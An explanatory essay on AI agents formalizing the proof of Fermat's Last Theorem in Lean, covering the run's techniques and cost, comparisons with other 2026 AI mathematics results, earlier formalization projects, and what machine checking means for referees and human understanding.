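Finally, a formalizer knows the work is finished when every statement has been proved, and until then can guess how much is left. The guesses in the Fermat run were often poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

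Someone looking for a new proof can't make such a list. In the Riemann attempt, the first 650 ideas Claude tried all failed. Those failures didn't show whether the next idea would succeed or whether the whole effort was hopeless. Claude continued because a staff member told it to try again.

### What Claude was given

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had four main sources: the 1995 exposition, the Imperial College blueprint, the 106 Lean files they adapted from earlier projects, and Mathlib. The blueprint is a detailed 86-page plan for the first phase of Buzzard's project.

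The 106 files are less than 0.2% of the files in the finished proof, but that share understates their value. According to Claude's assessment, some of the code for combining rings at different levels, the central part of the Taylor–Wiles argument, came partly from Buzzard's project.

The agents also relied on the model's memory of the literature, which was sometimes incomplete. On the fifth day, one agent recalled that the prime 5 needs special care in the Taylor–Wiles step, but not why. It worked out that a certain group, which is zero for larger primes, is not zero for 5. This could affect the argument only if the group of all permutations of five objects, or its subgroup of even permutations, had a commutative quotient with four elements. Neither has a commutative quotient with more than two elements, so the agent concluded that the argument was safe.

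### What the agents had to find for themselves

An exposition can cite a standard fact in one line even if nobody has proved it in Lean. For such facts, the agents had to find a proof they could build from the available definitions and lemmas, and the standard proof was not always the best choice.

Later in the work on Mazur's theorem, an agent had to classify the line bundles on the modular curve X₀(*p*) modulo *p*. A line bundle attaches a line to each point of a space. If the space is a circle, the lines can form a cylinder or, with a half twist, a Möbius strip. Modulo *p*, X₀(*p*) consists of two lines, each with a point at infinity, that meet at several points. The agent first tried the usual geometric approach and got stuck.

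It then turned the problem into algebra. The curve can be covered by pieces that each consist of two ordinary lines, with coordinates *x* and *y*, joined at finitely many points. Suppose that *x* = 0 is joined to *y* = 0, and *x* = 1 to *y* = 1. A function on this space is a pair of polynomials *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) with

*f*(0) = *g*(0) and *f*(1) = *g*(1).

A theorem of John Milnor, often called Milnor patching, states that a line bundle on the joined lines amounts to a line bundle on each line and a rule for matching the two wherever the lines meet. Every line bundle on a single ordinary line is trivial, meaning that it has no twist. Only the matching rule is left, and it consists of one nonzero number for each join. If we choose 1 and 2, the conditions become

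*f*(0) = *g*(0) and *f*(1) = 2*g*(1).

This bundle has a twist. If it had none, some pair *f* and *g* would satisfy the conditions without ever being zero. A polynomial with no complex roots is constant, so *f* and *g* would be constants with *f* = *g* and *f* = 2*g*, which makes both zero. The geometric question is now about pairs of polynomials and a short list of numbers, which is far easier to handle in Lean. The agent also recognized the result as the description it was already using in its own model.

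Later the same day, an agent working on Langlands–Tunnell had to show that a space *V* of functions is finite-dimensional. *V* contains the functions on a region *D* of finite volume that a certain averaging operator leaves unchanged. The agent had been arguing that this operator is compact, a strong property that implies the result. Proving compactness requires controlling how quickly the functions can change and what happens at the far ends of *D*.

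The agent then noticed that an argument by Roger Godement avoids compactness. It needs only one fact about averaging, that for some constant *C*, no value of a function φ in *V* is larger than *C* times ‖φ‖. Here ‖φ‖² is the integral of φ² over *D*. For real-valued functions, the argument is short:

1. Choose *n* functions φ₁, …, φₙ in *V* so that each φᵢ² has integral 1 and the product of any two different ones has integral 0.
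2. Fix a point *x*, and let *S* = φ₁(*x*)² + ⋯ + φₙ(*x*)². Combine the functions into φ = φ₁(*x*)φ₁ + ⋯ + φₙ(*x*)φₙ.
3. The value of φ at *x* is *S*, and ‖φ‖² is also *S*. The fact about averaging gives *S* ≤ *C*√*S*, so *S* ≤ *C*².
4. This is true at every point *x*. Integrating both sides over *D* gives *n* ≤ *C*² · volume(*D*).

For example, if *C* is 3 and *D* has volume 2, *V* has at most 18 dimensions. The agents still planned to use compactness elsewhere, but this result no longer depended on it.

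Sometimes an agent found an elegant argument but couldn't use it. On the ninth day, one wanted to show that the number of symmetries in a certain group divides the degree of a function that the symmetries leave unchanged. As a simpler example, the function *z*⁶ doesn't change when we rotate the complex plane by a third of a turn. The equation *z*⁶ = 1 has six solutions, and the rotations sort them into two sets of three, so 3 divides 6. The agent called the general version "a beautiful route". But the argument requires an exact count of zeros, including repeated ones, and the agents had not yet proved the theory needed for that, so the agent went back to its original plan.

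Specialists know Milnor's theorem and Godement's argument well, so the agents did not add new theorems to mathematics here. They had to recognize that an old result fitted a new situation, which is also a large part of discovering a proof. The difference is that they already knew the statement they wanted was almost certainly true.

### What the formalization cost

The successful run took 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem in the final proof and 460 per line of Lean. A line contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. The Next Web calculated a cost of $300,000 from Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million tokens. That figure is only illustrative, because it leaves out input tokens and running an internal model costs Anthropic less than the list price.

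Earlier attempts at the proof had failed. DAPLab credits the new platform, Prove2Me, with the later success, and The Next Web treats it as the only change. But Anthropic doesn't report a controlled comparison, and the successful run could reuse code from the failed ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own case studies can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

The obvious comparison is with Buzzard's project at Imperial College London.

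| | Claude's proof | Imperial College project |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days, after failed attempts | October 2024 to September 2029 |
| Money | About $300,000 at list price | £1 million grant |
| Route | The 1995 exposition | A modern route planned mostly by Richard Taylor |
| What it assumes | Lean's three axioms | For now, deep results known by the late 1980s |
| Who writes it | AI agents | People, with human review of every change |

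The two projects prove different things. The Imperial project follows a modern route that avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem. It aims at a general modularity lifting theorem, whereas Claude proved only the case it needed. In its current phase, the Imperial project assumes other deep results, including Mazur's theorem on points of finite order. Buzzard explains on Xena that the grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and for a document that will let people explore the modern proof. The £1 million therefore pays for different work from Claude's, and Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

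Formalizing smaller results has become cheap. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues report that six agents turned a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty) into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, using two subscriptions that cost about $400. They compare this with an earlier project by another group, which produced 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook for an estimated $100,000. That group paid for each token and used an older model, so the price difference doesn't reflect efficiency alone.

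### Why 129 pages is the wrong denominator

The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) defines the de Bruijn factor as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The formal proof here has 13 million lines of Lean and the human proof takes up 129 pages in the *Annals*, which is about 100,000 lines of Lean per page. At 40 lines per printed page, the factor is about 2,500.

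This number is misleading because the 129 pages cite theorems without including their proofs, and Claude had to supply those proofs. Buzzard describes the formalized material as "thousands of pages of the literature". Nobody has counted the pages, but the table shows how much the answer changes if we assume 5,000.

| Formal text | Human text | Lines of Lean per printed line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's proof, 13 million lines | 129 pages | About 2,500 |
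| The same without boilerplate, 10.5 million lines | 129 pages | About 2,000 |
| The same without boilerplate | 5,000 pages | About 50 |
| The combinatorics textbook, 130,000 lines | 500 pages | 6.5 |

Dividing the 13 million lines by 5,000 pages still gives only a rough ratio, because the lines don't cover everything in those pages. The agents proved many results only in special cases, so they skipped parts of the pages. They also took general background from Mathlib, whose lines aren't included in the 13 million.

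Part of the remaining difference from the textbook comes from how the agents worked. Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer, counted 60,475 files in Claude's proof, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines in Claude's proof and 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich suggests that this is because Prove2Me gives each theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs. However, over 900 of Claude's files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines.

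The factor also depends on the subject. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post reports factors of around 1,000 for some formal proofs about Turing machines, which are simple theoretical models of a computer. Written proofs in that field leave out most of the details of what the machine does at each step.

### Three AI discoveries of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, as Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), was that any polynomial map of complex variables has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u*, *v* − *u*²). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks small areas, is 1 everywhere.

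Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables and announced it in a short post on X on 20 July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a formal check in Isabelle dated the same day, when Lean versions also appeared.

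The check was quick because verifying a counterexample to this conjecture takes almost no theory. It requires calculating nine partial derivatives, combining them into a determinant, and showing that two different points map to the same point. The simplicity of the check doesn't make it easier to find the right polynomials among infinitely many.

Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis but did not succeed. Alpöge's Lean proof settled it in November 2026. Claude did show that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line that, according to the hypothesis, contains all of them. The previous record was 41.6%. Claude's proof combined recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. All of this work was already published, but nobody had seen that it could be combined this way.

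Claude also had to check whether anyone had already published the result, so its agents downloaded 54 papers. A formalizer never needs to do this, and hopes that as much as possible is already known.

The largest of these efforts was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 agents found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a solution can develop a singularity. The table compares OpenAI's figures for the work, as quoted by Simon Willison, with those for Anthropic's two projects.

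| | Fermat formalization | Zeta function result | Navier–Stokes blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | The theorem and a full proof | Related results | Related results |
| Agents | Dozens | About 60 | About 10,000 |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 31 million | 130 billion |
| Time | 11 days | Two sessions, the second lasting a day and a half | 88 hours |
| Lean version | The whole project | Made in parallel | 17 hours more |

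The Fermat formalization used almost 200 times as many output tokens as the zeta function result, so verification, which The Next Web calls "the easier half", did not always take fewer tokens in these cases. Formalizing a proof takes many tokens when Lean lacks the background mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample needs very little background and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs an enormous amount, regardless of how hard each was to find.

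Discovery is less predictable, however, because a discoverer can spend as much as a formalizer and find nothing, whereas a formalizer who chooses a proof with no gaps will eventually finish. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it tried, less than half of them on Navier–Stokes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars".

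The Navier–Stokes agents also had more to go on than "discovery" suggests. OpenAI started after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and such rumors give a discoverer some of the confidence a formalizer has that the effort is worthwhile. Scientific American reports that the proof followed a method similar to that of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the same problem, though the two sides dispute how the similarity arose. Many discoverers probably start with some information, though less than a published proof would give them.

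### How Lean helps with discovery

Lean can be useful before a proof is complete. Anthropic reports that Claude has often written Lean versions of new results while still working on the proofs. Claude appears to use the finished parts to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical experiments.

A formal proof covers every case, which experiments can't do. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, so someone who tested those 40 cases might well believe that it always does. But for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 · 41. A discoverer can build on a checked lemma without worrying that an untested case will fail. Experiments are still useful for finding false statements, because one counterexample is enough to refute a statement and takes much less work than a failed proof.

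A discoverer can also use Lean to test a plan by stating several lemmas, leaving their proofs as `sorry`, and checking whether the lemmas together imply the theorem. If they don't, there may be no point in proving them. A formalizer following a good exposition learns less from this test, since the author has already worked out which lemmas are needed.

The remaining `sorry` marks show exactly which steps are unproved. In a formal version of Wiles's 1993 proof, the lemma that needed the Euler system would have remained unproved, although no one at the time was close to being able to formalize such advanced number theory.

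Some mathematicians now wait for this kind of check before they announce a result. In September 2026 Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations that Lean had verified. He held back a fourth, about a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its verification had not finished.

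## What the formalization adds to an accepted proof and what it leaves to human readers

Mathematicians already accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude formalized it. Buzzard wrote on Xena that they learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from Claude's version. He was already 99.9% sure of the existing proof, and he attributed the remaining 0.1% of doubt to formalization, which has made him more suspicious of the literature than most of his colleagues are. As far as he could tell, the Lean code follows the early papers faithfully and adds no new ideas.

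Buzzard was excited all the same, because the method could soon reach papers that he trusts much less.

### How much confidence a check can add

A check matters more for those papers, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a correct result always passes the machine check and a wrong one passes one time in 1,000, perhaps because of a kernel bug or a misread statement.

This example assumes that the check passes every right result and one in 1,000 wrong ones. Buzzard's confidence in Wiles's proof began at 99.9%. Among a million results that are each that likely to be right, about 1,000 are wrong and about one of those passes, so confidence rises to 99.9999%. Among a million new results with even odds of being right, about half a million are wrong and 500 of those pass. They make up about 0.1% of the 500,500 results that pass, so confidence rises from 50% to 99.9%.

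| Confidence before the check | After, if 1 wrong result in 1,000 passes | After, if 1 wrong result in 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.995% |
| 99% | 99.999% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

Even a perfect check could raise confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem by only a tenth of a percentage point. The last column is for a careless check, such as one where nobody reads the formal statement properly. Carelessness makes almost no difference when the theorem is already accepted, but a new theorem would still have a 5% chance of being wrong after such a check.

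Small doubts also add up. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of 100 independent papers should be only about 90% sure that all of them are correct. If machine checking raised confidence in each paper to 99.9999%, confidence in all 100 would rise to about 99.99%. So even if a number theorist learns almost nothing from checking one famous theorem, they still have good reason to want the whole literature checked.

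### The papers behind the two papers

Claude's proof also covers the theorems that Wiles could simply cite, at least in the cases that the argument needs.

Lean has not checked the cited papers themselves. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people often call by the same name. One is to find any Lean proof of a given statement, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a whole text so that each definition, statement and argument matches the source. Claude's agents did the first task, which is easier. A mistake in Mazur's 1977 paper could therefore have gone unnoticed if an agent proved the affected result another way or never needed it.

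The formal version also makes every assumption visible. Buzzard complains on Xena about papers that rely on results "known to the experts", and hopes that formalization will show exactly what they assume. A mild example is the "minor modifications" of Mazur's argument that Wiles didn't write out in his paper. A Lean proof has to include any modification it uses.

Readers can experiment with assumptions too. Changing 3 ≤ *n* to 2 ≤ *n* in the final theorem makes the build fail, because 3² + 4² = 5² is a counterexample. Anyone who suspects that a lemma assumes too much can delete an assumption and compile again. If the proof still compiles, the assumption was unnecessary. If it fails, either the lemma is false without the assumption or this particular proof relies on it.

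A referee reads a paper once and usually leaves no public record of how closely, but anyone with the hardware can repeat the machine check. Buzzard writes in a later post on Xena that he first tried it on his own machine, inside a sandbox in case the AI-written code deleted his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a bigger machine.

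Most people will have to take somebody's word for the result. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, only a small group of specialists has ever known Fermat's Last Theorem to be true. Everyone else relied on those specialists, and can now rely on a program as well. The program has the advantage that people can test it with false proofs, as the Lean Kernel Arena does, while journals don't test their referees that way.

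### Three earlier cases

Mathematicians had formalized difficult results before, and what they found gives some idea of what to expect from checking the literature.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of it joint work with Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of several hundred pages and extensive computer calculations. The *Annals* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005.

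Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty and began a formalization called Flyspeck. He and his colleagues finished it in August 2014 with the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, confirming the theorem. Like Claude's agents, the Flyspeck team followed a reorganized version of the argument instead of the original text. They also published a list of errors in the original, none of them fatal. A central part of the proof was a list of 5,128 graphs describing the possible forms of a counterexample. In *Flyspeck I: Tame Graphs* (2006), Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz verified that the list was complete and cut it to 2,771.

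Peter Scholze's case was different because his theorem had not been through ordinary refereeing. It was in lecture notes on his joint work with Dustin Clausen, and in December 2020 Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that he still had doubts about it and suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. A formal check, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, had verified the critical part by the middle of 2021. It found one problem that worried Scholze for a day. The argument used a lower limit on the sizes of certain elements, but an element of exactly that size need not exist, just as 0 is a lower limit for the positive numbers but isn't one of them. Small changes fixed the problem. Scholze thought that an informal check would probably have missed it, and he also came to understand better why his proof works.

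The third case concerns some of the groundwork for Fermat's Last Theorem. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) note in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* that Wiles and his collaborators used crystalline cohomology, among many other tools. The theory attaches algebraic invariants to geometric objects in settings where one can't divide by some whole numbers, which is a problem because integrating *T*ⁿ requires dividing by *n* + 1. Pierre Berthelot followed a suggestion by Grothendieck and built the theory on systems in which expressions such as *T*ⁿ/*n*! are defined as separate objects, even when division by *n*! is impossible.

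If we write *T*₍ₙ₎ for the object that stands in for *T*ⁿ/*n*!, the multiplication rule in the simplest case is

*T*₍ₘ₎ · *T*₍ₙ₎ = ((*m* + *n*)!/(*m*! *n*!)) · *T*₍ₘ₊ₙ₎.

For example, *T*₍₁₎ · *T*₍₁₎ = 2*T*₍₂₎, just as *T* · *T* is twice *T*²/2. Modulo 2, the right side is zero, although *T*₍₂₎ isn't. So we can't recover *T*₍₂₎ by squaring *T*₍₁₎ and dividing by 2, and have to put it in separately.

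The hard part is to show that sums of such objects can also be raised to a power and "divided" by *n*! consistently. Norbert Roby published a proof in the 1960s, but Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) report in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* that his construction contained a mistake. Specialists mostly use the result without working through the full details, which take over 100 pages.

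Buzzard reported the discovery in December 2024, in a blog update on his own formalization. He was sure the theory could be saved, because mathematicians had used it so heavily for decades that a real failure would have shown up. Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already published a sketch of a proof that avoids the mistake. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández have since formalized the first steps of the construction in about 10,500 lines of Lean. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk *Formalizing Fermat* (2025), Buzzard listed holes in "old mathematics" among the unexpected consequences of his project.

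In all three cases the theorem held, but the written proof needed work. This supports mathematicians' trust in results that many people use, but it also shows a weakness in refereeing, which missed Roby's mistake. We can't infer from three famous cases how often a check would overturn a result, because people choose to formalize theorems they already believe and care about. Results in papers that few people have used are probably more likely to be wrong, but until recently formalizing them took far too much work. Buzzard expects machines to go through his own field, the Langlands program, and flag every incomplete argument.

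### Thirteen million lines that nobody reads

Six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a group of leading formalizers called the achievement impressive but wrote that the code "probably has little ongoing value" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*). They argue that because nobody seriously doubted the theorem, a formal version is worth having only for what people can do with it beyond establishing correctness, such as generalizing results, connecting distant subjects and improving definitions.

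Claude's code is poorly suited to human readers. It proves the famous theorems only in the cases that the argument needs. According to Anthropic, the release contains no comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. When an agent recognized Milnor's theorem in a problem about line bundles, it described the idea in its reasoning, but the Lean file contains only the finished steps, with machine-made names.

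About two weeks after the run, Claude listed some of the ways in which its code would fail Mathlib's rules.

| | Claude's proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines | Over 900 | 2 |
| Exceptions to the limit on computing effort | About 11,700 files | 5 lines |
| Explanations of definitions and major theorems | None | Required |
| Repeated theorem statements | About two in five inside the proof files | Wants each general statement proved once |

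The limit in the second row stops Lean from spending too long on any one declaration. Claude's project starts with a limit 20 times the normal one, and some files raise it to 2,000 times or remove it. Proofs that need this much computation are slow to check and tend to break when Lean changes.

Mathlib's contribution rules would also be an obstacle, even if the code were tidy. Under the rules, which Claude's assessment quotes, people must disclose their use of language models, and "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need almost 29 years to understand the 10.5 million lines that aren't boilerplate. The rules also protect the reviewers, who had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026. Mathlib suggests a separate repository for projects that want to move faster.

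For topics that Mathlib still lacks, such as Néron models, Claude proposed that people write their own versions and use its files as a worked reference. A sphere-packing project suggests that even this may save less effort than it seems to. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. Avigad and colleagues report that the team tried to clean up the AI-written code for dimension 8, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and threw it away. The team then wrote its own version, also with plenty of help from AI.

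In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said that the products of autoformalization "are now robust enough to be built upon", but in October he put his name to the judgment that this one has little lasting value. Both can be true, because the October post is about the proof's value to people. In Claude's many-layered proof, agents used one another's theorems without understanding how they had been proved, but a mathematician who wants to adapt an argument has to understand it first.

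### Proof as a social process

The worry about unread proofs is older than Lean. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that formal proofs could make software trustworthy. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem when it holds up as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, generalize it and use it in other work. Formal verifications of programs, they said, are so long and tedious that nobody will do this with them. They imagined a programmer who comes back after several hours to find thousands of lines of verification and the message "VERIFIED", and asked how much the programmer really knows.

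Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that mathematicians don't decide which by voting. He was right about truth, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were mainly asking why people should believe that a particular proof is valid. Wiles's proof fits their description well. Mathematicians lectured on it, simplified it and extended it to all elliptic curves, which gave them better reasons to trust it than the referees' reports alone.

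Claude's proof has had almost no scrutiny from human readers, but it is still very unlikely to be wrong, because people scrutinize the software and definitions it relies on instead. They read and attack Lean's kernel, write rival checkers and argue about the bugs, and thousands of projects use Mathlib's definitions. Every proof that Lean accepts benefits from this work. In 1979 it was reasonable to ask who would check the checker. A large community now does, though the summer of 2026 showed that it has to keep doing so.

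The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means to that end. Many mathematicians had been uneasy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with a long computer calculation in 1976. Thurston thought this was mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem is true and the calculation didn't help them, rather than because they doubted the result.

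Thurston also recalled that early in his career he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that few others could absorb, and within a few years people were leaving the field. He later concluded that it would have been better to spend more time helping others to think the way he did. Avigad and colleagues similarly warn that using AI to formalize everything as fast as possible could discourage good research, and that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

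One reply to Thurston is that formalization can produce understanding. Scholze learned something about his own theorem from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and Avigad and colleagues describe the pleasure of finding, while formalizing by hand, that a concept works better in a slightly different form. But in both cases people did much of the formalizing. In eleven days of working on their own, the agents produced no comparable insight into Fermat's Last Theorem, or at least none that Buzzard noticed.

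### What remains for referees

In 1908 a prize of 100,000 gold marks was announced for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic notes that it attracted 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. Somebody had to read each one to find the mistake. An editor who can ask for a Lean proof no longer has to do this, since a wrong argument won't compile and the author has to find out why. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much reading this could save. OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, according to Xena, and none of the three came with Lean code.

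A referee who receives a Lean proof still has to find out what it proves. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it does.

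Sometimes just reading the statement is a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. In its usual form, the theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left one off, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a statement whose list had an extra, meaningless entry could still be proved, because the list would still contain all the groups.

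Most new research has no formal statement. In August 2026, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presented Lean statements of 50 *Annals* theorems, covering about 20% of the papers the journal has published since 2020. Buzzard's team had to add many definitions to Mathlib to write these statements. He called getting anywhere near 100% a formidable challenge, because many of the remaining theorems involve objects that take a great deal of theory to define. The goal of the grant behind the collection is hundreds of statements, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*. Until such statements exist, referees of most *Annals* papers have to check correctness by reading the proofs themselves.

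AI can write formal statements, but somebody still has to compare them with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. By their analysis, resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in general. Their result doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers. A referee can also ask the author what a sentence means, an option the theorem leaves out.

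The fullest recent example of human review after a machine check comes from physics. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts, chaired by David Gross, a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The committee decided to examine the proof before releasing it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions match those that physicists and mathematicians use, and whether the formal proof agrees with the written one.

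This turned out to be necessary. In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Existence theorems are especially prone to this problem, because they show only that something has the listed properties, and the list may be incomplete. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Kernel checking could not have shown that these tests were needed, because the weaker theorem was valid.

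The committee also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". Lean gives little help with this. It can list every theorem a proof uses from its libraries, but if an author takes an idea from a paper and proves everything again, the code shows no connection. Only a reader who knows the literature will recognize the source. Friedman raises a related problem with OpenAI's 722 papers, which name the company as their only author. This is very unusual in mathematics, and it leaves readers with no individual to ask about a source or hold responsible for an omission.

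Mathematicians were already arguing over credit for rigorous work in the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, who is now one of the five members of the Yang–Mills committee, and Frank Quinn argued in 1993 that when one person guesses a result and another proves it, a large share of the credit should go to the one who proves it. Thurston's essay was a reply to them. The people who supplied the ideas have a stronger claim to that credit when a machine can supply the rigor in a few hours.

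Referees also judge whether a result matters and whether the paper explains it. The kernel applies the same rules to *n* + 0 = *n* as to Fermat's Last Theorem. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function because both added to understanding and other mathematicians soon built on them. They consider OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution almost certainly correct but its written proof "mostly incomprehensible". A referee could reasonably send such a paper back, even with a correct Lean proof attached. Anthropic similarly does not think that a formal proof should replace an exposition that people can understand.

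After the difficulty of refereeing the Kepler proof, the *Annals* adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They need not check the computer part line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors in it. A similar rule would suit papers with a Lean proof, provided that the human part includes the formal statement and its definitions.

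The Yang–Mills committee caused considerable controversy by withholding OpenAI's files while it examined them. The members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a group shouldn't set such a rule for itself, and on 25 November they released everything they still held, with each item marked as unassessed.
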